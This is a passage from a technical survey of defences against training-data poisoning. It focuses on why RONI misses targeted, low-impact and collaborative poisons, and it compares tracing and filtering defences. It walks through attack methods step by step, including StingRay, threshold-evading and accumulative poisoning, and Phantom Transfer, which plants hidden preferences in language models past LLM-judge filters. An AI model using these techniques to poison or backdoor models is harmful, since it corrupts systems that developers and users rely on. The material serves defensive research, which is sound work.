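Validation can miss an attack that uses no trigger if the validation set doesn't test the behaviour that the attack changes. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 everyday requests concisely. They then removed every answer in which they could detect a reference to the subject. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers. Other models fine-tuned on it learned to answer briefly, but many also began to name the chosen subject as their favourite.

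Filters that examine the data did not stop this. The researchers tried eleven, including a language-model judge given full details of the attack and a second model that paraphrased every answer. The judge flagged fewer than 6% of the poisons. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the data about the United Kingdom and asked it about its favourite country. It named the United Kingdom in 50% of its answers after a random tenth of the examples had been removed, 56% after filtering by the judge, and 44% after paraphrasing. Models trained on clean data almost never named the chosen subject.

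None of the eleven methods trains a model with and without an example and compares the results on held-out data. The experiments therefore show that a defender can't rely on inspecting the text, but they do not test RONI. They do give some reasons to expect that it would struggle:

- By default every example in the dataset was a poison, so a defender who drew the base training set from it would be comparing two poisoned models.
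- Success depended on the percentage of poisons, unlike in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. One poison among 100 clean examples would probably have little effect.
- A validation set of ordinary requests would mostly measure whether the answers were good, and the poisons taught the intended skill.

However, direct questions can easily reveal this change. When the researchers asked a model poisoned to favour Ronald Reagan about its favourite things, a second model flagged it as suspicious in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the opinion appeared only after a trigger.

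### Larger and more varied validation sets

A defender could respond by using more validation data. In the example at the start of this section, a poison that lowers accuracy by 0.005 percentage points would cause an average of one additional error in a validation set of 20,000 examples. With a few million examples, the defender could measure the poison's effect quite precisely.

To reject a poison, the defender must also distinguish its measured effect from the effects of honest data. Honest points make the model slightly better or worse too, and those differences are real, so they don't disappear as the validation set grows. Suppose the true effects of honest points on accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points. Under the rule from the 2010 version of RONI, the rejection threshold is then about 0.03 points below the median, and a poison that lowers accuracy by 0.005 points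 passes however large the validation set is. A larger set helps only if sampling error was hiding the poison, which might happen in a moderately narrow attack where each poison does a lot of damage.

Adding variety to the validation set has a similar limit. If the defender collects extra examples of the attacked group until it makes up 10% of the set instead of 1%, the measured effect becomes ten times as large. But the defender can't do this for every group at once, because the shares must add up to 100%. With 100 groups of equal weight, each makes up only 1%. Measuring accuracy separately for each subgroup avoids this problem, if the defender can name the groups. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on single tasks in language models, likewise tests the target task and the benign tasks separately.

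The groups an attacker targets may not match the defender's categories. Jagielski and colleagues found that their clusters only partly matched descriptions a person would give, such as "older white men". They got similar results with 50 to 400 clusters, so an attacker can also choose a group much smaller than those the defender checks.

Xu and colleagues suggest looking for vulnerable inputs instead of groups. Their simplest method trains many networks on clean data and records how often each gets an input right during training. Attacks succeeded 94% of the time on the inputs that networks most often got wrong, but for some classes only 47% of the time on those they nearly always got right. A defender could fill a validation set with these error-prone inputs and would be more likely to catch an attack on one of them. But predictions on these inputs vary even without an attack, so adding honest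 training points would probably also change them often and cause false alarms. The set would also leave out the safest inputs, where attacks still often succeed.

To catch an attack on one future input, the defender would have to guess that input, or something close to it, and include it in the validation set. To catch a backdoor, the defender would have to include the trigger, and a trigger of ten lower-case letters could be any of about 140 trillion strings. An ordinary trigger, such as a kind of file path, is easier to include by accident. A validation set of requests from the company targeted in Hu and colleagues' experiment might well contain the right kind of path, but one from any other company probably would not.

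Even a defender who has the target input can miss the poisons if each has little effect on its own. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* reports that RONI and a variant that measured effects on the target both missed most such poisons in a malware detector.

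## Attacks that keep each point's impact below the threshold

RONI measures the marginal impact of one candidate point at a time. An attacker can therefore evade it with a set of poisons that do a lot of damage together, even if each does almost none alone.

### Harmless one by one, harmful together

Suppose a classifier labels an input by a majority vote of its five nearest neighbours in the training data. The attacker chooses a target whose five nearest neighbours all have the correct label, then adds wrongly labelled poisons even closer to the target. Each new poison replaces the farthest of the five neighbours.

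| Poisons present | Correct votes–wrong votes | Prediction | Prediction after removing one poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–0 | correct | – |
| 1 | 4–1 | correct | correct |
| 2 | 3–2 | correct | correct |
| 3 | 2–3 | wrong | correct |
| 4 | 1–4 | wrong | wrong |

A defender who adds any one of these poisons to clean data sees no change. If exactly three are present, removing any one restores the correct label, which would expose all three. But if the attacker adds a fourth, removing any one also changes nothing, so the defender measures zero impact in both tests, even when the validation set includes the target. This problem is separate from dilution, where averaging over many inputs hides the damage.

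A defender who draws the base training set from the suspect data might include other poisons by chance. With four poisons among 10,000 training points, the candidate changes the target's label only if the base set contains exactly two of the other three. The chance of this is about one in 3,400 for a random base set of 100 points and 37.5% for one of 5,000. Small base sets, which make a single dictionary email easy to detect, therefore make it harder to detect poisons that work only in groups.

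*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same effect on a small, clustered artificial dataset. Removing any one point from a cluster of two or more left the model's decisions unchanged, so its leave-one-out value was zero, and only a point alone in its cluster had any measurable value.

Models whose predictions shift gradually, rather than being decided by votes, have a similar problem. Suppose a model predicts the mean of its training data and trains on 100 honest values with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker adds 40 values of 6. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about one in six of them is at least that high, so a 6 isn't suspicious.

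One poison moves the prediction from 5 to 5.01 and raises the mean squared error on honest validation data from 1 to about 1.0001. All 40 move the prediction to 5.29 and raise the error to about 1.08. That increase is more than 800 times the increase from one poison, because it grows with the square of the shift in the prediction. When a model already fits the validation data well, a small change in any direction barely raises its error, so the defender sees very little of the first poison's harm.

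The attacker's progress towards a particular wrong prediction doesn't have to start this slowly. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters training data for models that learn from pairs of images and text, uses the approximation that each poison adds its own contribution to the attacker's goal. A small set of poisons can then succeed only if their contributions all push towards the same behaviour and add up to enough. If the attack needs a total effect *E* and the attacker keeps each poison's effect below *τ*, the number of poisons *m* must satisfy

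$$m > \frac{E}{\tau}$$

In this simple model the attacker can always get under a lower limit by using more poisons.

### How StingRay chooses its poisons

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* turned this idea into a targeted attack called StingRay. The attacker can supply training data but can't choose the labels, so the poisons have to be correctly labelled. In outline, the attacker works with a local model, trained on data like the victim's, and does the following:

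1. Pick a training point that is close to the target and already has the label the attacker wants the target to get.
2. Give it a few of the target's features, but not so many that its own label would change.
3. Estimate the harm this one point would do, and discard it if the estimate exceeds a set limit.
4. Add the point to the training data and retrain the local model. Repeat until the model mislabels the target and there are enough poisons, or until the budget runs out.
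5. Call off the attack if the local model's overall performance has dropped too far.

The attacker gives different poisons different features of the target. Each poison still looks much like an ordinary example of its class, but together they teach the model to associate the target's features with the wrong label. The attacker also makes spare poisons in case the defender removes a few.

The paper describes the impact check in step 3 in two ways. In the main text, the attacker measures a poison's harm on other data, much as a RONI defender would, and so prepares for that defense. In the appendix, the attacker discards any poison that changes the prediction for the target too much, which prepares for target-aware RONI (tRONI). This second check also limits how much each poison can contribute to the attack, so the attacker may need more of them.

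The limit in three of the four applications was 50%, but the paper doesn't specify what this is a percentage of. It may be the share of small trial models that mislabel the target after training on the poison, since the paper's version of tRONI measures impact this way. If so, the limit was loose, because a single poison point could pass even if it made 40% of the trial models mislabel the target.

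### Four applications

The researchers tested StingRay on four kinds of model:

- **Images:** a neural network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.
- **Malware:** a detector of malicious Android apps, trained on tens of thousands of apps.
- **Exploit prediction:** a model that uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities attackers will be able to exploit.
- **Breach prediction:** a model that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach from signs such as badly configured servers.

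The table gives the results for an attacker who knows the victim's data, features and training method. Remaining performance is the poisoned model's score divided by the clean model's. The score is accuracy for images and F1 for the other three. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases found.)

| Application | Attacks tried | Average number of poisons | Success rate | Remaining performance |
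|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 | 16 | 70% | 0.97 |
| Malware | 1,717 | 77 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Exploit prediction | 1,932 | 7 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Breach prediction | 2,002 | 18 | 34% | 0.98 |

The image attack reduced accuracy on non-target inputs the most, because the network also mislabeled other photographs similar to the target. The clean network's accuracy was 78%, so a ratio of 0.97 means a loss of about 2.3 percentage points. A defender who compared the finished network with a clean one on 10,000 images would notice that loss. But it averages only about 0.15 points for each of the 16 poisons, or one extra error in roughly 700 images.

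The image figures also depend on an unusual advantage for the attacker. The researchers first trained the network on clean data, then updated it with small batches in which at least an eighth of the images were poisons. Sixteen poisons scattered at random through 50,000 images would probably have had less effect.

In exploit prediction, the attacker could change only the features that came from Twitter and often ran out of vulnerabilities suitable for imitating the target. The breach figure averages a 63% success rate when the attacker could change many of the relevant features and a 5% rate when the attacker could change few.

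### RONI's results against StingRay

The researchers didn't assume the defender has clean validation data. They used the iterative version of RONI described earlier, which draws its comparison data from the suspect training set and lowers the rejection threshold in stages. Saini suggested this approach in his 2008 thesis, but the researchers knew of no one who had tried it.

In the two applications where RONI produced results, removing the points it rejected never led the model to label the target correctly again. RONI found no poisons in the malware data. Performance fell slightly after screening, to 0.98 of the clean model's for malware and 0.97 for exploit prediction, which suggests that RONI rejected some useful unpoisoned points.

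These results cover only part of the experiment. RONI was too slow for the image network and the breach predictor. On malware, it often failed to find small training sets that produced a working model, and it finished on only 97 successful attacks, about 11% of the total. Even if RONI fixed 3% of such attacks, it would have about a 5% chance of fixing none of 97. The attacks on which it finished may also differ from the others.

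The lack of a clean validation set probably wasn't the main reason RONI failed against StingRay. The poisons made up about 0.1% of the malware training data and 0.3% of the exploit data, so a random sample would have contained very few of them. But nobody has tested the 2010 version of RONI, with its separate calibration set and checked labels, against StingRay.

### The threshold race

A defender who misses weak poisons can lower the rejection threshold. An appendix to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* tests this on the malware detector. The researchers made poisons, sorted them into four groups by estimated impact, and measured how many RONI caught at each threshold.

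RONI missed most of the low-impact poisons. As the threshold fell, the number of poisons it caught and the number of honest points it rejected both rose roughly linearly. The main malware test, in which RONI found no poisons, probably used weaker poisons or higher thresholds. An attacker can respond to a lower threshold by making poisons with even less impact, and the researchers concluded that it is hard to choose a threshold by hand that protects against targeted attacks.

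A hypothetical example shows why the attacker has the advantage. Suppose the training set has 50,000 clean points whose impacts follow a bell curve, and the attack needs a total effect of 60 standard deviations. The attacker keeps each poisoned point's impact just within the threshold, and these impacts add up.

| Rejection threshold | Honest points rejected | Poisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | about 70 | 20 |
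| 2 standard deviations | about 1,100 | 30 |
| 1 standard deviation | about 7,900 | 60 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | about 15,400 | 120 |

Moving the threshold from three standard deviations to one makes the defender reject another 7,800 honest points, while the attacker needs only 40 more poisons. The actual numbers could be better or worse for the defender. In the 2010 spam experiments, RONI rejected far more honest mail at three standard deviations than a bell curve predicts. But in many models an attacker can't keep weakening the poisons indefinitely, because eventually they would be no different from honest data.

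*Dancing in the Dark* (2018) found the same tradeoff in a system that uses RONI to test many participants' contributions to a shared model. In its experiments, half of the participants were attackers and the threshold ranged from 0.5% to 5%. With lower thresholds, the system expelled attackers sooner and the model recovered faster, but false alarms did more harm. The problem was worse when participants added random noise to their contributions to protect their privacy, because the noise makes honest contributions look harmful.

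### What limits the attacker

Weak poisons are useful only if the attacker can supply enough of them. StingRay was limited to 425 poisoned apps against the malware detector, about 0.5% of the training set, and most of its failed attacks used all 425. The researchers suggest that some targets are too far from the boundary between the two classes. Each poison can also require resources, such as a network of fake accounts to post on Twitter.

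An attacker can poison many examples when the training data is collected from the web. Han and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset such as LAION-400M, or 40,000 of 400 million examples, by buying expired domains that the dataset linked to.

The attacker also needs to know a good deal about the victim. The StingRay paper tested this on the malware detector by limiting what the attacker knew or could change. These tests left out the impact check, so the results show only whether the poisons worked. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded on the attacker's local model and the share that then succeeded on the victim's model.

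| Attacker's situation | Success on local model | Success on victim's model |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Has 10% of the victim's training data | 69% | 27% |
| Has 8,514 other apps from the same source | 53% | 21% |
| Has 43,865 other apps from the same source | 36% | 29% |
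| Can change only about 40% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Keeping features secret protected the detector best. An attacker who knew a fifth of the features would have expected 79% of the attacks to work, but only 3% worked. Keeping the training algorithm secret helped much less. Attackers with less data were also more likely to overestimate their success, because a model trained on few examples is easier to fool than the victim's model.

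Secrecy did much less to protect the image network. The attack's success rate stayed between 62% and 78% in all eleven versions of the test, even when the attacker couldn't see the outer part of the images, used a smaller network or had different training data. The researchers think publicly available network designs would help an attacker here.

Labels assigned by someone else can also undermine an attack. The researchers created thousands of altered Android apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. It flagged about 11% of the altered apps whose originals still counted as harmless. An attacker would lose these poisoned apps because they would enter the training set labelled as malware.

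To stay below RONI's threshold, the attacker must also estimate each poison's impact correctly without the defender's exact data. RONI caught some poisons that the attacker had judged safe. The researchers attribute this to the attacker using a sample of the training data, because a poison can look less harmful in a sample than it is in the full set. An attacker can allow for such errors by aiming well below the threshold, but would then need more poisons.

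### Later attacks that limit the visible harm

Later researchers have built limits on visible harm directly into their attacks, although few have tested RONI itself. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, studied models that keep training on new data as they arrive. A company that runs such a model may watch its accuracy and stop the training if it falls sharply. Their attacker therefore does the harm in two stages. During a preparatory stage, the attacker alters the incoming data but keeps the validation loss *V* within a tolerance *γ*:

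$$V(\theta') \le V(\theta) + \gamma$$

Here *θ* is the parameters the model would have had without the attack, and *θ′* is its parameters after the preparatory stage. Within this limit, the attacker tries to make the model as sensitive as possible to one later batch of data, the trigger batch. In terms of the gradient score described earlier, the attacker makes the product of the validation gradient and the trigger batch's gradient as negative as possible, so that a single training step on that batch raises the validation loss steeply. Monitoring accuracy doesn't reveal this sensitivity, because accuracy depends on the current parameters and not on the effect of the next training step.

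In one experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy was still 82.09% after 1,000 preparatory updates, but one further update on a clean trigger batch reduced it to 27.66%. A single poisoned batch without preparation reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

The larger drop comes from experiments that simulate federated learning, where the attacker can alter the numerical updates sent to the model. When the attacker could alter only the training images, the largest drop was about 12 percentage points, from 78.5% to 66.1%. Altering 10% of the images in each preparatory batch caused a drop of about 6 points.

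Pang and colleagues tested their attack against anomaly detection and limits on the size of each update, but not against RONI. In the experiment above, a very strict limit on update size kept accuracy at 81% but slowed learning. A defender who tested each batch on a copy of the current model before accepting it would notice the trigger batch, but would then reject honest data and keep the model that the attacker had already altered. RONI usually trains small models from scratch, so it might miss the preparatory poisons, which the attacker adapts to one particular model in its current state.

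The attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* limit how unusual each poisoned point looks. The attacker places the poisoned points close together, so that each has near neighbours, and searches only among points that the defender's filters would accept. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, despite five kinds of anomaly detector. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, which are strong advantages.

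The researchers did not test RONI, which might do better here than the anomaly detectors because poison that doesn't look unusual can still have an unusually large effect. The attacks are indiscriminate, so ordinary validation data would show the damage. If the harm to the spam filter grows in proportion to the share of poison, each 1% of poison adds about 7 percentage points of error, which is roughly the effect of adding one poisoned example to a base training set of 100.

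*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), a study of malware detectors, also concentrates on defences that look for abnormal data. Its attack exploits cases where antivirus programs and machine-learning detectors disagree about a file, and succeeded 92% of the time without a defence. The study tested six defences, which did not include RONI. One reduced the success rate to 55% for one detector, but most combinations of detector and defence left it close to the original.

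RONI has been tested directly against at least one strong attack on regression models. In 2018 experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, it failed to protect the models consistently, even though the attacker did not deliberately limit the impact of each poisoned point. With 8% poisoned data, the predicted warfarin dose changed by at least 75% for half of the patients.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, added an explicit penalty for being easy to detect. Their attacker maximises

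$$\alpha\,V(\theta_P) - (1-\alpha)\,R(P)$$

where *V(θ_P)* is the validation loss after training on the poisons *P*, *R(P)* is the estimated risk of detection, and *α* sets the balance between damage and stealth. The researchers rescale the two terms so that neither dominates. For a single poison whose value differs from the clean model's prediction by *e*, their risk formula is proportional to

$$(e^2 - \sigma^2)^2$$

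where *σ* is the typical error on honest data. The risk is therefore lowest when the poison is wrong by exactly the typical amount, like the values of 6 in the earlier example. The attacker compensates for such weak poisons by using many of them, up to 45% of the training data in the experiments. The researchers consider this realistic for data from sensors, because many devices of the same make share the same weakness and an attacker who can break into one can cheaply break into the rest.

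Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences they tested made the model worse than having no defence. The test setup may be part of the reason. Several of the defences reject a preset share of the data, which the researchers set at 40%, so at low rates of poisoning these defences had to discard many honest points. The researchers' own method, BayesClean, instead rejects points that fall outside a band around the model's prediction, and widens the band when the prediction is less certain. It did better than most of the others when more than 20–30% of the data were poisoned.

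Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested DUTI, which, like RONI, judges training points by their influence on the error for a small trusted set. They did not test RONI itself. DUTI performed well on three of the four datasets and poorly on the fourth, which contained Boston house prices. The trusted set for the house prices had only eight examples, while the others had between 48 and 296.

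## Tests aimed at a known target, a data source or a subgroup

RONI misses targeted poisons because it averages their damage over a validation set that barely covers the target, and because it tests each poison without the others it works with. Proposed fixes change what the defender measures, which data the defender tests together, or both.

### Measuring the effect on one known error

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* introduced target-aware RONI (tRONI) and tested it against StingRay. tRONI is for a defender who already knows of an input that the model got wrong. It measures each training point's effect on that input instead of on a validation set. The defender needs the input, its correct label and a list of rejection thresholds in descending order.

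1. Take a training point that is still in the data as the candidate.
2. Draw several small random subsets of the remaining training data, keeping only those that produce a model that labels the target correctly.
3. Add the candidate to each subset and retrain.
4. Reject the candidate if the share of retrained models that mislabel the target exceeds the current threshold.
5. After testing every point, move to the next lower threshold and repeat, leaving rejected points out of the new subsets.

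The condition in step 2 matters because the defender couldn't attribute an error to the candidate if the model was already making it. With 20 subsets and thresholds of 50%, 30% and 10%, a point that makes 12 models mislabel the target fails in the first round. A point that makes three models mislabel it fails in the last round, and one that changes only a single model's label survives.

The table compares the test with ordinary RONI. An attack counts as fixed if the model labels the target correctly again after screening. Remaining performance is relative to the clean model.

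| Application | Attack success, no defence | Attacks RONI fixed | Attacks tRONI fixed | Remaining performance after tRONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 50% | 0% | 15% | 0.98 |
| Exploit prediction | 6% | 0% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Breach prediction | 34% | did not finish | 20% | 0.96 |

The malware figures for both defences cover only the 97 attacks on which RONI finished.

tRONI did best on exploit prediction, where the attacks used only seven poisons on average and the attacker could change only some of the features. Because of random variation, it also measured a larger impact for the poisons it caught than the attacker had estimated. The paper points out that an attacker could adapt by demanding more confidence in each estimate before using a poison.

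The repair cut the exploit predictor's performance by a third, probably because many honest points also push a borderline target towards the wrong label. For example, a vulnerability that attackers will exploit may closely resemble several that they won't, and rejecting those honest examples makes the model's other predictions worse.

On malware, tRONI found few poisons because most had little effect on the target by themselves. StingRay's impact check can select for such poisons.

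The test also can't start until somebody notices the error. The client whose spam filter hid a contractor's bid may never find out that the bid existed. Once the defender knows the target and its correct label, correcting that prediction by hand is easy, so tRONI is more useful for finding out where the poisons came from and protecting similar inputs. Even then, poisoning may not have caused the error, since the clean image network in the same paper mislabelled 22% of its validation images.

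### Testing everything from one source together

In the earlier example of a classifier that takes a vote among five neighbours, removing one of the four poisons changes nothing, but removing all four restores the correct label. The defender doesn't know which points are poisons or how many there are. Even if the defender knew there were four, a training set of 10,000 points contains about 400 trillion groups of four, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take 13,000 years.

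Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed grouping training points by source. They assume each point has a record of its origin, such as the device, user account or firmware version, that the attacker can't forge. The defender trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without one source. If the second model is more accurate on a trusted set, the defender discards everything from that source, then moves on to the next. This takes about two training runs per source, while RONI needs several per point.

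They compared the method with the 2010 version of RONI on an artificial dataset with two features and two classes. The attacker flipped the labels of honest points and moved the points towards the other class. Compromised devices sent only poisoned points, and honest devices sent none. The table gives the finished model's accuracy when each device supplied 50 points. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

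| Devices compromised | All poisons removed | No defence | RONI | Testing by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 86% | 89% | 83% |
| 20% | 93% | 62% | 66% | 73% |
| 30% | 93% | 50% | 51% | 73% |
| 50% | 92% | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 70% | 91% | 50% | 50% | 56% |

Testing by source did much better than RONI once the attacker controlled a fifth of the devices, but it did worse than no defence when only a tenth were compromised. The rule has no margin for ordinary variation, so an honest device fails if the model does slightly better without its data, and the defender then loses 50 good points at once. A calibrated threshold like RONI's might prevent some of these mistakes.

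In a version with 100 points per device, neither method helped once half the devices were compromised. By then, both models the defender compares have trained mostly on poison. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a variant that starts from trusted data and adds one source at a time. This would be RONI with a whole source as the candidate.

The experiments used a lot of trusted data for such small problems. With 1,000 training points, the source test needed 120 trusted points to do better than no defence and about 280 to come close to removing every poisoned point. A classifier with two features could probably learn well from 280 checked points alone. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the standard trusted set and the training set each had 120 examples. The results show that testing by source can beat RONI, but the experiments didn't test the simpler option of training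 only on the trusted set.

A second version of the method needs no trusted set. The defender splits each source's data between training and evaluation, and leaves a source out of both while testing it so that its own data can't affect the result. In one simulation, removing 30 poisoned points from training moved a classifier's boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. When the source's other poisoned points stayed in the evaluation data, this removal appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the source passed. Leaving them out raised the measured accuracy to 93%, and the source failed.

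An attacker can respond by spreading the poisons over many sources. If four accounts each supply one of the four poisons in the voting example, removing any one account changes nothing. In the version without trusted data, the defender removes only the tested account's data from the evaluation, so the other accounts' poisons remain there and count in its favor. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to future work.

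The defender can respond by using broader groups. If an attacker breaks into many sensors of the same make and spreads poisons across them, grouping by firmware version lets the defender test those sensors together. But one rejection may then discard data from thousands of honest devices. Broader groups also don't help against an attacker who opens accounts that have nothing visible in common.

Testing all of a source's data together doesn't solve the problem of averaging. StingRay's attack on the malware detector used 77 poisons on average, which together reduced the detector's performance by about 1%. A defender who tested them all as one source would see little damage. Baracaldo and colleagues studied only attacks on overall accuracy.

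The result of a test also depends on what else is in the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisons can fail to plant a backdoor alone but plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They attribute this to the clean examples, from which the model learns that the trigger separates the two behaviours. A defender who trained a test model on one supplier's data alone could therefore find no backdoor and approve data that later produces one.

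### Measuring accuracy by subgroup

The defender can undo the averaging by measuring accuracy separately for each kind of input. The 2010 version of RONI does this in a simple form by counting ham and spam separately. With finer groups, damage to 1% of the inputs is no longer averaged with results on the other 99%, but each group needs enough validation examples of its own.

Suppose the models trained with and without the candidate disagree on a share *f* of the group's examples, and the defender rejects a drop of more than three standard errors. To have a 90% chance of catching a true drop of *d*, the number of validation examples in the group must be about

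$$m \approx \frac{(3+1.28)^2 f}{d^2}$$

The table assumes that *f* is 10%.

| Drop in the group's accuracy | Examples needed per group | Total for 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 180 | 18,000 |
| 5 points | 730 | 73,000 |
| 1 point | 18,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.5 points | 73,000 | 7.3 million |

In the earlier example, 100 poisons made a filter misclassify half of one kind of email, so each poison lowered accuracy on that kind by an average of 0.5 points. Detecting one such poison in a full training set would take 73,000 examples of that kind of email. If all 100 came from one account and the defender tested the account as a unit, accuracy would drop by 50 points. About 37 examples would be enough to detect that drop, even though the two models would disagree on about half of that kind of email instead of 10%. Measuring by subgroup and testing by source therefore work much better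 together than either does alone.

Testing more groups also creates more chances to reject honest data by mistake. If measurements followed a bell curve, a comparison with a threshold of three standard errors would wrongly reject an honest candidate about 0.14% of the time. With 100 independent groups, about 13% of honest candidates would fail at least one comparison. At an error rate of 1.5% per comparison, which is closer to RONI's real rate on email, 78% would.

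Raising the threshold to four standard errors would lower the bell-curve figure from 13% to 0.3%, but would require about 50% more validation examples. The higher threshold would not protect useful new examples that do make the model slightly worse on some older kind of example, and a test with 100 groups gives the defender 100 chances to notice such a loss.

An attacker can make the damage harder to detect by targeting inputs that are spread across several of the defender's groups. If the targeted inputs make up 5% of one group, a 50-point drop in accuracy on them lowers that group's accuracy by only 2.5 points.

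### Tracing an error back to its poisons

Like tRONI, later methods start from a known error, but they consider many training points together. Lin and colleagues compare models trained on random subsets of the data. This can find poisons whose individual effects are masked by other poisons in the full training set, because some subsets contain just enough poisons for one more to make a difference.

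To limit false positives, the method gives every real point a decoy, which is a made-up record of which training subsets included the point. This record is drawn in the same way as the real one but is not used in training. If decoys often score as high as real points, the scores are weak evidence of poisoning, and the defender raises the score required to label a point poisonous.

The table shows results for several attacks. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned items that the method flags. The numbers of models come from the formula the researchers used. For the last three rows, they fine-tuned an existing model on each subset instead of training from scratch.

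| Data | Poisoned items | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-target attack | 10 of 4,960 images | 980 | 96% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 20 of 49,970 images | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 50 of 50,000 images | 18,700 | 98% | 87% |
| ImageNet photographs, backdoor | 5 of 5,025 web sources | 740 | 100% | 78% |
| Amazon reviews, backdoor | 11 of 1,000 users | 2,600 | 99% | 97% |

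The method rarely flags clean data as poisoned, but it can miss many poisoned examples. It also takes a lot of computation, although the defender can reuse the same models to investigate later errors. The researchers set the number of models using the true number of poisoned examples, which a real defender wouldn't know.

Grouping reduces the number of models needed. In one test, Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups of 1,000 by time. They trained each model without some whole groups and without some users from the remaining groups, so they could use the same models to identify suspicious groups and then suspicious users. With about 1,500 models, grouping found 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false accusations, while the version without groups still found none.

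Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) train fewer models in *Poison Forensics*. They treat poisoning as a group effect and look for groups of training data that the attack can succeed without.

1. For each training example, estimate how the model's final layer would change if the model had learned nothing from it.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters according to these estimated changes.
3. Make the model "unlearn" one cluster, by fine-tuning it to give every class equal probability on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest.
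4. Test the unlearned model on the misclassified input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong label as before, the cluster is innocent, so set it aside.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no further cluster proves innocent.

In a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the original model's loss on the wrong label was 0.09, or about 91% confidence in that label. Its confidence rose to about 98% after it unlearned a cluster of clean data, but fell to 0.1% when it instead unlearned a cluster of poisons. The defender can measure the effect of a whole cluster rather than a single poison, so making each poison weaker helps the attacker much less.

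Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method's average precision was at least 98.4% and its average recall at least 96.8%. Influence functions reached less than 69% on both measures on the CIFAR-10 backdoor. Tracing one error took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a machine with one GPU. The poisons the method missed seem to have mattered little. In one attack on face recognition, leaving them out lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisons.

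Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the tracing worked. One tried to split the poisons into two clusters. The backdoor in a face-recognition model still worked at least 97% of the time, but the tracing's precision and recall stayed around 97%, probably because all the poisons trained the model to do the same thing. Another attacker made the poisons' effects resemble those of clean images. By the time precision had fallen to 96%, the attack's success rate had dropped from 99.5% to 28%.

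These results are much better than tRONI's, but the defender still has to detect an attack in progress and keep the exact input that caused the error, including any trigger. The method traces only the attack behind that error and leaves other backdoors in place.

Researchers have since applied tracing to language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 instruction examples so that a short trigger changed the sentiment of the model's answers. Its method started from a prompt that set off the backdoor and found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Ordinary gradient methods did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. However, all the poisoned examples contained the same trigger as the prompt, which makes them easier to find.

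Two other recent papers cover systems that the earlier methods don't fit. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) deals with code-completion models, whose developers don't usually keep the gradients that some tracing methods need. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers chatbots that look up documents before answering. The poison is in the document collection, so the investigator can repeat the search and remove the documents responsible for the wrong answer until none remain among the top results, without retraining the model.

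### Filters that don't measure accuracy

Tracing comes too late to prevent the first error, so some recent filters look for patterns that a group of poisons needs in order to work. *TraceGuard* screens image-text pairs by measuring whether examples with similar images also have similar text, how often phrases recur, and whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its image's neighbours better. It uses existing public models for these comparisons and doesn't train the defender's model.

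Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. In 13 of them, the attack succeeded 1% of the time or less after filtering. But in one case the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, even though the filter had removed 91% of the poisons.

The filter works only when the pattern is common enough to stand out. When the researchers varied the amount of poison in one attack, the filter missed the poisons at every rate they tested below 5%. An attacker on web-scale data may need far less than 5%. An attacker who knew the method could also vary the wording. For one backdoor, using two alternative phrasings cut the share of poisons removed from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success after filtering from about 2% to 16%. The filter also discarded 5–20% of datasets that contained no poison.

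Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, limit how far any one example can move the model in a training step and add random noise, instead of trying to identify poisons. This halved the damage from randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poison. Against targeted attacks with several poisons, it only increased the number of poisons the attacker needed.

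## Rejecting harmful updates in federated learning

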